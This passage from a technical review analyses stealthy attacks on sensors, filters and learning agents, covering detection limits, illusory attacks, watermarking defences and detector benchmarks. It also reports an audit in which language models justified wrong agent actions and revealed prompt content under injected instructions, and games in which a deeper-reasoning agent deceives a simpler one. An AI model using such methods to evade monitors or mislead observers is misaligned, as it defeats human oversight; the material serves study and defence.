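where x lists the unknown quantities, z lists the readings, e lists the meter errors, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. The operator computes an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimate moves by c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

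which is the same as before. The false readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the unknowns had really changed by c.

With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always build an attack that keeps the readings consistent. For example, suppose three meters measure the flow in one pipe, the flow in another, and the total. An attacker who controls the first meter and the total meter can add 5 to both readings, and the flows will still add up.

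Attackers who can choose their meters usually need far fewer than this. In a standard test network with 1,122 meters, the formula gives more than 820. But Liu and colleagues found that 10 well-chosen meters were usually enough to introduce a specific error into one chosen quantity, and that 4 were enough to introduce some error. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could build an attack about 60% of the time.

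Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version of the paper, explain why the attack is hard in practice. The attacker has to know the network's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong. The result depends on a linear model of power flow, which becomes less accurate in large grids.

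The check also compares the meters at only a single moment. A filter that stored the previous water level would register a jump of 5 in both gauges, and the innovation might set off an alarm. To find out which attacks no test can detect, we need to consider everything the operator observes over time.

### Two hypotheses and the KL divergence

An operator watching a stream of observations has to decide whether there is no attack and the observations follow a distribution P, or there is an attack and they follow a different distribution Q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test adds up the logarithm of Q(o)/P(o) over the observations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. No other test with the same false alarm rate detects the attack more often.

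During an attack, the average of this logarithm is KL(Q ‖ P), so the KL divergence measures how much evidence of the attack an observation provides on average. In the slow drift, the attacker kept the average innovation at 1 instead of 0, and its variance stayed at 8. An innovation of ν then contributes (ν − 0.5)/8, which averages 0.0625 nats during the attack. (The signed CUSUM test adds up ν − 0.5, so it uses the same evidence.)

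A rate of 0.0625 nats means that a typical reading multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.06. An operator who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 needs about 147 readings to reach even odds, and by then the water-level estimate is 74 units too high.

The KL divergence also limits tests that nobody has invented yet. An alarm is a yes-or-no function of the observations, and processing data can never increase the KL divergence between two hypotheses. A detector with detection rate d and false alarm rate α must therefore satisfy

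d ln(d/α) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − α)) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

The left side is the KL divergence between the alarm's behavior with and without the attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with P and Q exchanged, which also holds. The table applies the formula to the slow drift at a 5% false alarm rate. It also shows the detection rate of the best test for an operator who knows the drift's direction.

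| Readings | Total KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on detection rate | Detection rate of the best test | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 14% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 43% | 30% | 5 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 63% | 47% | 10 |
| 50 | 3.13 | 100% | 80% | 25 |

The same reasoning applies to anything an operator computes from an agent's beliefs. A complete record of the steady filter's estimates keeps all the evidence, because dividing each correction by the gain recovers the innovation. But squaring the innovations cuts the KL divergence from 0.0625 to about 0.0036 nats per reading. An operator who records only the Bayesian surprise, which depends on the square, therefore loses about 94% of the evidence of this attack and can't recover it by analyzing those records later.

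For operators who watch continuously, Chongder (2026), in *Q-TRACE*, uses a theorem by Gary Lorden. When false alarms are very rare, the average delay before detection is at least about

ln(average time between false alarms) / (KL divergence per reading)

In the slow drift, making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 37 readings to the delay, and the estimate moves another 18 units in that time. The formula can be far off when false alarms are more common. With one false alarm every 40 days, the formula gives a delay of 110 readings, but the signed CUSUM test needs only about 50.

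So far, P has been a single known distribution. In practice many conditions count as normal, and an attack only has to resemble one of them. Chongder therefore measures the KL divergence from the attacked observations to the closest normal distribution. For the slow drift, the divergence is zero if the operator counts a real rise at the same rate as normal.

Chongder's own subject is quantum key distribution, in which two parties use pulses of light to agree on a secret key. In one attack, an eavesdropper shines light into the sender's equipment and learns its settings from the reflection. If a filter keeps this light from reaching the receiver, the receiver's data have the same distribution as they would without the attack, so no analysis of those data can detect the eavesdropper.

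### Strict and epsilon-stealthiness

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses this approach to define stealth without choosing a particular detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector ever has a detection rate above its false alarm rate. A detector that ignores the data and guesses at random already has equal rates, so the observations don't help detect such an attack.

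An ε-stealthy attack can leave some evidence. Consider any detector whose chance of missing the attack always stays below some fixed level under 100%. As the number of observations k grows, the operator can usually reduce its false alarm rate αₖ. The attack is ε-stealthy if, for every such detector,

lim sup −(1/k) ln αₖ ≤ ε

In other words, the false alarm rate cannot shrink faster than e^(−εk) in the long run.

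Bai and colleagues then proved that an attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the KL divergence between the attacked and normal observations is zero at every step. An attack can be ε-stealthy only if the KL divergence per step is at most ε in the long run. This condition is also sufficient if the observations are ergodic, meaning that their long-run averages settle at their expected values. The slow drift is therefore 0.0625-stealthy, and in the long run an operator who wants to keep detecting it can halve the false alarm rate at most about once every 11 readings.

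The KL divergence per step has two parts. One measures how far each innovation's distribution departs from what it would be without an attack, and the other measures how much the innovations depend on earlier ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep both parts small.

### A limit on damage

Stealth can also limit the harm an attacker does. Bai and colleagues studied an attacker who replaces the commands to a machine but leaves its sensors alone. At the sluice, this attacker might secretly move the gate while the agent thinks it is in a different position. For one gauge, their bound on the average squared error in the agent's predictions is

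P + S(g − 1), where g = 1 + 2ε + ln g

Here P is the prediction variance without an attack, S is the variance of the innovation, and g is the largest solution of the second equation. If ε is 0, then g is 1, so a strictly stealthy attacker of this kind does no damage.

In the water-level example, P is 4 and S is 8. With ε at 0.0625, g is about 1.59, and the average squared error can rise from 4 to at most 8.7. The typical error can then grow from 2 units to about 3. An attacker who knows the agent's intended commands can reach this limit by adding suitably chosen random movements to the gate, even without knowing the water level.

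The slow drift has the same ε, but its error has no limit because the drift falsifies the gauge. When the gauge has not been tampered with, the innovation contains the agent's true prediction error plus sensor noise, so a large error produces large innovations. This no longer holds when the attacker controls the gauge, because the innovation then measures only how far the prediction is from a false reading.

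### When the error stays bounded

In some systems, even an attacker who falsifies all the sensors can do only limited damage. The damage is limited if past errors fade, as they do when the water level tends to return to a known normal value. The table shows the effect of the slow drift on water levels that return to normal at different speeds or not at all, with the gain still at 0.5 and the average innovation at 1.

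| Share of a deviation that remains at the next step | Error after 10 readings | Error after 50 readings | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 25 | None |
| 105% | 6.3 | 105 | None |

The last row describes an unstable system, in which deviations grow unless a controller corrects them. Some aircraft are unstable by design because this makes them easier to maneuver. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) explain in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that an attacker who controls every sensor of a linear system can cause serious damage without detection only if the system is unstable. They extend this result to many nonlinear systems. If the system is unstable by itself but stable under its controller, an attacker can push it arbitrarily far from safety with an arbitrarily small chance of detection. The attacker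 only needs to cause a tiny deviation, then report sensor readings that hide its growth.

Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, considered attackers who can falsify some commands as well as some readings. Such an attacker can make the error as large as they like without changing the innovations exactly when some combination of false commands and readings leaves every innovation unchanged. The attacker makes the error grow by adding together scaled and delayed copies of that combination. The error can grow without limit only in the linear model, because a real river has banks and a real gate has a maximum opening.

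Khazraei and Pajic object that ε-stealthiness is too loose a definition, because a constant KL divergence per step accumulates, and an operator who waits long enough may eventually detect the attack. Their stricter definition requires that no detector's detection rate ever exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε. An attack meets this definition if its total KL divergence over all time stays below ln(1/(1 − ε²)).

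Even this definition allows an attack on the water gauge. Suppose the attacker makes the average innovation 1 on the first reading, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. The KL divergence depends on the squares of these numbers, which have a finite sum, so its total never exceeds about 0.10 nats. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the best possible detector catches this attack only 12% of the time, even with unlimited readings. But the error in the estimate depends on the sum of the numbers themselves, which grows without limit. The average error passes 2 on the 31st reading, enough to open the gate when the true level is 50. After that it grows very slowly, reaching 7 only after about 675,000 readings.

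### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that make a series of decisions, including those trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). An ε-illusory attack changes the agent's observations to reduce its reward as much as possible, while keeping the KL divergence between the distributions of observation and action histories with and without the attack at or below ε. A perfect illusory attack changes some observations but has a KL divergence of zero.

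Their simplest example has a single decision. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state, then chooses between two actions. The returns they report are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state A, 1/2 for the right action in state B, and 0 for the wrong action in either. Over six typical rounds, the three cases give the following results.

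| | Rounds in state A (2) | Rounds in state B (4) | How often the agent sees A and B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Sees A both times | Sees B every time | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| Attack without a stealth constraint | Sees B both times | Sees A every time | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | Sees B both times | Sees A twice and B twice | 2 and 4 | 1/6 |

The unconstrained attack deceives the agent in every round, but the agent then sees A twice as often as it should, about 13 times in 20 rounds instead of 7. The illusory attacker avoids this by letting the agent see the truth in half of the B rounds. This lowers the attacker's reward by only 1/6, and the agent can never detect the attack from what it sees.

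This works only if the agent does not learn its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent must infer its reward from its observations, so false observations corrupt the reward too. They add that real rewards often arrive late, perhaps after the damage is done. If the agent received its true reward after each round, it would see the average fall from 1 to 1/6 and soon realize that something was wrong.

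The agent can also defend itself without detecting the attack. If it ignores its observations and always chooses the right action for state A, it earns an average of 2/3 whether or not there is an attacker. This is less than the 1 it normally earns by trusting its observations, but much more than the 1/6 it earns by trusting them under attack. Ignoring its observations is the better of these two policies if the agent thinks the probability of this attack is above 40%.

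### Trusted messages and redundant sensors

An attacker who achieves zero KL divergence has usually controlled everything the operator looks at. In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) describe the extreme case of an attacker who knows a linear system and controls all its commands and readings. This attacker can make any change the controls allow and hide it by subtracting its effect from the readings, as the attacker did who raised the river while lowering the gauge's readings. To detect this attacker, the operator needs evidence that the attacker cannot calculate or alter.

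Authenticating only some sensor readings can be enough to limit the harm from a stealthy attack. In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jovanov and Pajic (2017) studied networks in which sensors attach a cryptographic code to only some messages, because attaching one to every message would overload the network. They proved that, with suitable timing, either the error the attacker causes stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable, even if the attacker knows which messages will carry the code. In three case studies of car systems, control remained satisfactory with codes on fewer than 10% of messages.

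Suppose every 20th reading in the slow drift carries a code. After 19 false readings, the estimate is 9.5 too high, and the honest reading produces an average innovation of −9.5. With a 5% false alarm rate, the single-step test raises an alarm about 92% of the time. If every fifth reading carries a code instead, each honest reading is less likely to raise an alarm, but it also corrects half the error before the error grows large, so the average error never exceeds 4. The codes, like digital signatures, wouldn't help if someone lifted the float by hand.

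Redundant sensors help when the attacker can reach only some of them. If one of two gauges is false, the operator can see that they disagree but not which one is correct. If one of three is false, the two correct gauges agree, so the operator can identify the false one. Ignoring noise, an operator needs k + 1 gauges to detect up to k false ones, and 2k + 1 to recover the true level.

Sensors that measure different quantities need a more general rule. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if the operator can still work out its state after losing any k sensors. Without noise, exact recovery from k false sensors is possible if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) points out that recovery is impossible when more than half the sensors are false.

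Counting sensors can be misleading. The power-grid test network had 1,122 meters, but a few well-chosen ones could still support a false estimate because too few others measured the same part of the grid. Extra meters help most in such areas, but they also need to be hard to attack together, unlike the island's four meters, which share a hub.

### Secret probing signals

Some attackers replay real sensor readings recorded earlier. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop while it drove the centrifuges too fast. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves that in a replay attack like this, the innovations settle back to their normal distribution. Once they do, a chi-squared test raises alarms no more often than it would without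 an attack.

Physical watermarking can expose the replay. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands and checks whether the readings respond. Suppose the agent makes gate adjustments that change the water level by random amounts with a variance of 1. The filter includes each adjustment in its prediction, so in normal operation the adjustment is uncorrelated with the next innovation. Replayed readings do not respond to the new adjustments, so the product of each adjustment and the next innovation averages −1 instead of 0. Over 100 readings, this average is about 3.5 standard deviations from its normal value.

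Larger adjustments reveal the attack sooner. With a variance of 4, the agent would need only about 25 readings for the same result, but the water level would also vary more. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this trade-off between detection and control. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing the watermark that maximizes the KL divergence for a fixed increase in control cost, then applying a CUSUM test to the innovations and the watermark together. When false alarms are rare, doubling the KL divergence roughly halves the delay before detection.

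Watermarks can expose attacks other than replays. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) proved in *Dynamic Watermarking* that watermarks can work even if every sensor is malicious and the sensors cooperate. The proof requires honest actuators (the devices that carry out commands), a secure network and a linear system that the defenders understand well. Under these conditions, sensors that avoid detection can add only distortion whose long-run average power is zero. Because the guarantee concerns a long-run average, it does not rule out an attack that fades, such as the one with average innovations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The method also cannot tell a malicious sensor from a broken one.

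An agent that only reads reports cannot use a physical watermark, because it issues no commands in which to hide one. A watermark also fails against an attacker who controls both the sensors and the actuators and can subtract the effect of any tampering. For this case, Griffioen and colleagues describe a "moving target defense", in which engineers secretly vary how the system behaves. The attacker must then calculate false readings from an outdated model, and the resulting errors can reveal the attack.

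All of these defenses depend on something the attacker cannot reach, which Griffioen and colleagues call a root of trust. This is the random number generator for a watermark and the honest sensors for a redundant set. Defenders may be able to guarantee a root of trust only part of the time, so Griffioen and colleagues also calculate how long a system can safely run under a stealthy attack before engineers have to restore it. In the slow drift, an operator who can tolerate an average error of 10 would need to restart the filter from a trusted measurement at least once every 20 readings.

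## Simulated attacks on the observations of learning and filtering agents

The mathematical limits on detection require a model of the agent and its surroundings. Many agents instead learn how to act from millions of practice steps, and nobody can predict on paper how they will respond to false observations. Researchers therefore attack them in simulation and measure what happens. A successful simulated attack shows what is possible under the conditions its designers chose, such as an attacker who can overwrite every sensor, but not how often those conditions hold in practice. The conditions are therefore as important as the damage in assessing the threat.

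### Illusory attacks on four control tasks

Illusory attacks limit the KL divergence between attacked and normal histories. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested them on four standard reinforcement learning tasks, in work first posted in 2022 and later revised. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum it applies a turning force to balance a pendulum. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, it controls the joints of a simulated body to move it forward. The agents had finished training before the attacks began and did not adapt to them.

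Franzmeyer and colleagues mainly compared ε-illusory attacks with SA-MDP, an older attack that also uses reinforcement learning to find false observations that reduce the agent's reward. SA-MDP limits the size of each change but does not try to keep the sequence of observations plausible. They gave both attacks the same size limit.

To detect the attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a method that Haider and colleagues published in 2023. It trains a group of neural networks on normal runs to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, then scores the prediction errors. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a CUSUM rule and set it to raise a false alarm in 3% of episodes. The table shows the average reward and, in parentheses, the share of episodes that set off an alarm.

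| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ε-illusory attack did about two-thirds of the older attack's damage in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, slightly more in Hopper and nearly all of it in CartPole. It never raised the alarm rate much above normal.

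The perfect illusory attacks had no effective size limit and used the symmetry of the tasks. If the pole starts out leaning left, the attacker reports that it leans right, which is an equally common starting position. The attacker then simulates the task from that false start and shows the agent the simulation, so the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The attack did severe damage in CartPole but reduced the agent's reward in Hopper by only 29%.

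In both kinds of illusory attack, the attacker had access to the rules that determine how each task moves from one state to the next. Someone attacking a real robot would have to learn an approximation of these rules, and errors in the approximation might make the attack detectable.

The ε-illusory results also depend on how the experiment measured stealth. The KL divergence between whole histories is hard to estimate, so Franzmeyer and colleagues penalized the squared difference between each false observation and the one expected under the task's rules. Their detector also scored prediction errors, and they adjusted the attack to the detector's sensitivity in each task. The low alarm rates therefore show that an attacker who prepares for this detector can evade it, but a detector that scores something other than prediction errors might do better.

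In HalfCheetah, the existing detector raised no alarms in 1,000 attacked episodes, when it would normally have raised about 31. Only about 4% of normal runs of 100 episodes would pass without an alarm, so an operator who saw no alarms in 100 episodes would have some reason to investigate.

*CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on images, includes a version of the illusory attack that simplifies the stealth condition further. It penalizes the distance between each false image and a predicted clean one. This keeps individual images plausible, but small errors in the same direction could still add up to strong evidence over a long sequence.

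Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate students watched a normal video of CartPole and one of Pendulum, then judged whether further clips showed the same system. They said the system was different in 81% of the clips with SA-MDP attacks, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack.

The students may have judged the subtler cases poorly, since they rejected a third of the normal clips, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. With roughly 120 judgments of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points between illusory attacks and normal operation. The instructions also avoided mentioning attacks, whereas a trained operator would know what to look for.

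### Detectors tested since then

Three of the researchers who developed illusory attacks later helped build a detector that addresses a weakness in the detector they had beaten. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) gave agents noisy observations, then made the noise at each step depend on earlier noise without changing its overall size. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous step above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the noise affected only the observations, the prediction-error detector averaged 0.59.

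Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics over the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighboring values, and checks whether they are unusual. In CartPole, it scored between 0.81 and 0.93. With a CUSUM rule added, it raised an alarm after an average of 13 to 23 steps, depending on the type and strength of the noise, while the older detector took 79 to 199. DEXTER was worse at recognizing large, sudden disturbances. When a strong outside force acted on the cart, it scored 0.56 and the older detector scored 1.0, so the researchers suggest combining the two.

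The DEXTER paper mentions illusory attacks as a reason to look for patterns over time, but does not test DEXTER against them. Like any detector that sees only the agent's observations, DEXTER could not detect a perfect illusory attack. It might detect an ε-illusory attack that minimizes only prediction errors, at least until the attacker also trains against DEXTER.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each task. The paper's own detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict each step forward in time and another to predict it backward. It compares how well the two models fit with how well they normally fit at that point in an episode, and averages the result over 20 steps.

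| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of anomalies | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| Prediction-error detector | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |

The delays are for detectors set to flag 5% of normal steps. A simpler version of ACTI with only the forward model performed at least as well on most measures, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. The scores are for faults caused by random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings or a stuck actuator. None of these faults was designed to avoid detection, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work against an adaptive attacker.

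The comparison also revealed a problem with a common way of testing detectors. Anomaly scores tend to drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a researcher introduces a fault halfway through and compares later scores with earlier ones, this drift can be mistaken for detection of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues labeled the later parts of entirely normal runs as anomalous, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect them. The researchers avoided the problem by comparing each faulty run with a normal run at the same time step. In an early trial without this correction, giving a detector the agent's action as input seemed to improve its AUROC by 0.09. With the correction and more agents, the improvement was 0.01.

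Attacks have also improved. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two other detectors on three Atari video games. The detectors usually caught more than 70% of the observations altered by two older attacks, but often missed those altered by a new attack that takes timing into account. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used an image generator to show agents plausible but false scenes. This greatly reduced the agents' reward, even when they used similar generators to clean up what they saw.

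*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that is mathematically guaranteed, given enough time, to find an attack with high probability while avoiding false alarms, even if the attacker stops and restarts. The guarantee requires the defender to have an information advantage over the attacker. A defender can have little such advantage against a perfect illusory attacker, who knows the task exactly and controls every observation.

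### Learned attacks on vehicles

In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (October 2026), ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed tested an attacker who knows much less. The attacker does not know the vehicle's equations, the filter's gain or the detector's limits, but has long recordings of normal driving, can read messages on the vehicle's internal network and can overwrite one sensor's readings. A neural network learns from the recordings to produce readings that are as far as possible from the truth but still fit the normal pattern across all the sensors. The driving conditions during the attack must match those in the recordings.

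In the first test, an attacker falsified the sideways position of a simulated electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 km/h. The vehicle went up to 2.51 m off course, although the lane allowed only 0.9 m on either side, and stayed outside the lane for 3.37 seconds. During the attack, a chi-squared test raised alarms on 0.7% of readings, compared with 0.9% in normal driving.

ud din and colleagues describe the attack's innovations as indistinguishable from normal operation, but their own figures suggest otherwise. The average of the chi-squared statistic was 2.21 during the attack and 3.01 in normal driving. The false readings may have been smoother than real ones, since a version of the attack trained only for stealth, which did almost no damage, lowered the average to 2.09. If successive values were independent, an average of 2.21 over just 100 readings would be more than 3 standard deviations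 below normal. The simulation produces 100 readings in a tenth of a second. A test that also raised an alarm when the innovations were too small might therefore have caught the attack quickly, provided that ordinary changes in driving did not have the same effect.

The researchers also tried five intrusion detectors from earlier research, each set to flag 1% of normal samples.

| Detector | Attacked samples flagged |
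|---|---|
| CANet | 0.1% |
| INDRA | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | 27.9% |

The attack evaded only the first two detectors, which monitored just the falsified sensor, although the study's opening summary counts all five as evaded. The other three compared several sensors and detected the effects of the vehicle's real movement. They would flag about 25 in 100 attacked samples instead of the usual 1, and an operator who counted alarms would probably notice the increase. However, the last two still missed about three-quarters of the attacked samples, even though they had trained on labeled examples of the same attack.

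The attack depended most on access to the other sensors' readings and memory of earlier readings. When the neural network could not use the other sensors' readings, the largest error it caused fell from 2.51 m to 0.83 m, just under the 0.9 m needed to leave the lane. When it had no memory of earlier readings, it caused enormous errors but set off the chi-squared test on 66% of readings. Encrypting the other sensors' messages might therefore limit the damage even if the attacker can still overwrite one sensor.

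Two further tests were more realistic. In the first, the method produced convincing false readings from recordings of a real Kenworth truck, but those readings were not used to control anything. The second connected real network hardware to a detailed simulation of a Scania truck on cruise control. Over a drive of 1,000 seconds, the truck's speed strayed by up to 7.7 km/h, while readings exceeded the detector's threshold only 0.43% of the time. This shows that the attack can run in real time on a truck's network, but not how often an attacker could gain the necessary access to a truck on the road, or whether the driver would notice the change in speed first.

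A single attack also gives only a minimum for the possible damage, because a better attacker might do more. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead calculate a region containing every state an attacker could cause without an alarm, assuming the attacker knows the system, its controller and its detector completely. They then redesign the controller to shrink this region without changing the controller's behavior in normal conditions, and demonstrate the method on a simulated process with four water tanks. Engineers need this kind of calculation to find a maximum for the damage, but it relies on a linear model and on the untouched sensors providing enough information about the system.

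### Language models explaining a corrupted belief

In a September 2026 audit, Raval and colleagues tested whether language models would alert operators to an agent's false belief. They used the German electricity agent described earlier, which estimates the level, trend and volatility of demand. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 200 hours from 2019–2020. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each received the agent's previous and updated beliefs, the new reading and the next hour's forecast, and wrote one sentence explaining the agent's action.

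None of the 30 explanations flagged the 600 MW attack, even when the belief was off by 490 MW. An explanation counted as flagging the attack if it pointed out a mismatch between the reading and earlier estimates, called the reading suspicious or recommended checking it. General expressions of uncertainty did not count.

Raval and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They used only one size of false reading, did not compare the language models with a simple detector, and wrote a prompt that discouraged checking. They asked the models why the agent had chosen its action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told them to focus on "the practical grid implications, not the math". They propose repeating the test with offsets from 0.1% to 25% of grid capacity and asking the models to flag inconsistent readings. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models might behave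 differently.

The models may not have had enough information to detect the attack. In the example Raval and colleagues quote, the false reading was 52,780 MW and the forecast was 52,300 MW. The agent had reduced the average forecast error from 2,613 MW to 403 MW, so a 480 MW gap between forecast and reading was not unusual. Each explanation covered a single step, and the models had no second measurement of demand. A human expert with the same numbers might not have raised a concern either.

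It is also unclear whether a simple residual test would have done better. A test calibrated to the model's stated sensor noise of 2 MW would catch the attack, but it would raise an alarm at almost every normal reading.

An engineer could instead set the limit from the agent's usual error of 403 MW. If the innovations are roughly Gaussian with that average size, their standard deviation is about 505 MW, and a limit with a 5% false alarm rate would be about 990 MW. The test would catch the first false reading only about 22% of the time. Later false readings would be harder to catch because the agent's belief moves toward them. Without knowing which limit a sensible operator would use, it is hard to say whether the language models missed an obvious attack or one that was hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

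Even a well-calibrated detector may not show the operator what is wrong. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) found that, in a simulated power network, fixed thresholds, CUSUM and chi-squared tests were poor at distinguishing false data from intercepted or blocked communications. A language model might help interpret an alarm if it could consult records from other sources.

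The false belief in the German example also had little practical effect, because the agent could change generation by at most 5 MW per step on a grid with about 50,000 MW of demand. The attack shows that a belief can be wrong while its explanation sounds normal, but it did not test how much damage would follow if the agent had more control.

Another experiment in the audit gives clearer evidence that the explanations were unreliable. For each model, Raval and colleagues selected 20 cases in which the agent had changed generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, even though its own planner rated an action in the correct direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. In one case, the reading was 49,840 MW and the forecast was 50,210 MW, but the agent reduced generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the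 agent was anticipating lower demand, even though the forecast in its prompt was for higher demand.

This time, the model had information that should have made it doubt the action. The exact failure rates are still uncertain because the prompt presented each action as a deliberate choice, and Raval and colleagues did not record how they selected the cases. They also did not formally define a wrong action until after they ran the experiment.

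An attacker could also target the explanations directly. When Raval and colleagues put hostile instructions in the text label attached to each reading, all three models revealed information from their prompts. Results for other kinds of instruction varied between models, and the study's table and chart are inconsistent for some of them.

The audit suggests several defenses, such as giving the language model a second estimate of demand from an independent source, or showing it several past steps and asking it directly whether the reading is consistent with them. Raval and colleagues did not test any of these or study whether human operators would believe the misleading explanations. The second estimate looks most promising, provided the attacker cannot reach its source.

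## Simulated games in which a more sophisticated agent deceives a simpler one

Unlike electricity demand, an agent can react to what an observer believes about it, and it may choose its actions to influence those beliefs. It can then deceive the observer without falsifying any readings. Researchers study this kind of deception in simulated games, where they control how deeply each player reasons about the other.

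### Depth of mentalizing

A player can hold beliefs about another player's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first player. The number of these layers is the player's depth of mentalizing. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) counts depth from −1.

| Depth | How the player sees its opponent | Role in the games below |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Has no model of the opponent's mind | Simple player |
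| 0 | As a player of depth −1 | Victim |
| 1 | As a player of depth 0 | Deceiver |
| 2 | As a player of depth 1 | Player who sees through the deceiver |

The paper's title combines the Hebrew letter aleph with the abbreviation for "interactive partially observable Markov decision process". In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published this mathematical framework for agents that plan while modeling one another.

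In this version of the framework, an agent of depth k assumes that its opponent has depth k − 1. It cannot represent an opponent of depth k + 1, because it would have to model an opponent that models the agent, which in turn models the opponent, and so on without end. The deeper opponent is therefore missing from the agent's hypotheses, so its prior probability is zero and, under Bayes' rule, stays zero whatever the agent observes.

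### The repeated ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues' main test is an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver has depth 0 and believes that the sender is one of three simple types. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often and ignores the replies. The other two types have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the amount they must keep from each unit before they gain anything. Both open with an offer close to zero, raise it after a refusal, and never go above an offer that the receiver has accepted.

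The receiver does best to refuse low offers from a threshold sender until they improve, but to accept every offer from a random sender, since refusing cannot change the next one.

A sender of depth 1 can predict how the receiver will respond to its offers. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would rarely make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the receiver considered "random" the most likely type throughout the game. The sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold was 0.5.

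The ruse works because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. Twelve offers of 0.1 have a probability of about 1 in 3 trillion, but so does every other sequence of 12. A long run of low offers therefore counts against the random type only by making the threshold types look more likely, which may happen too late.

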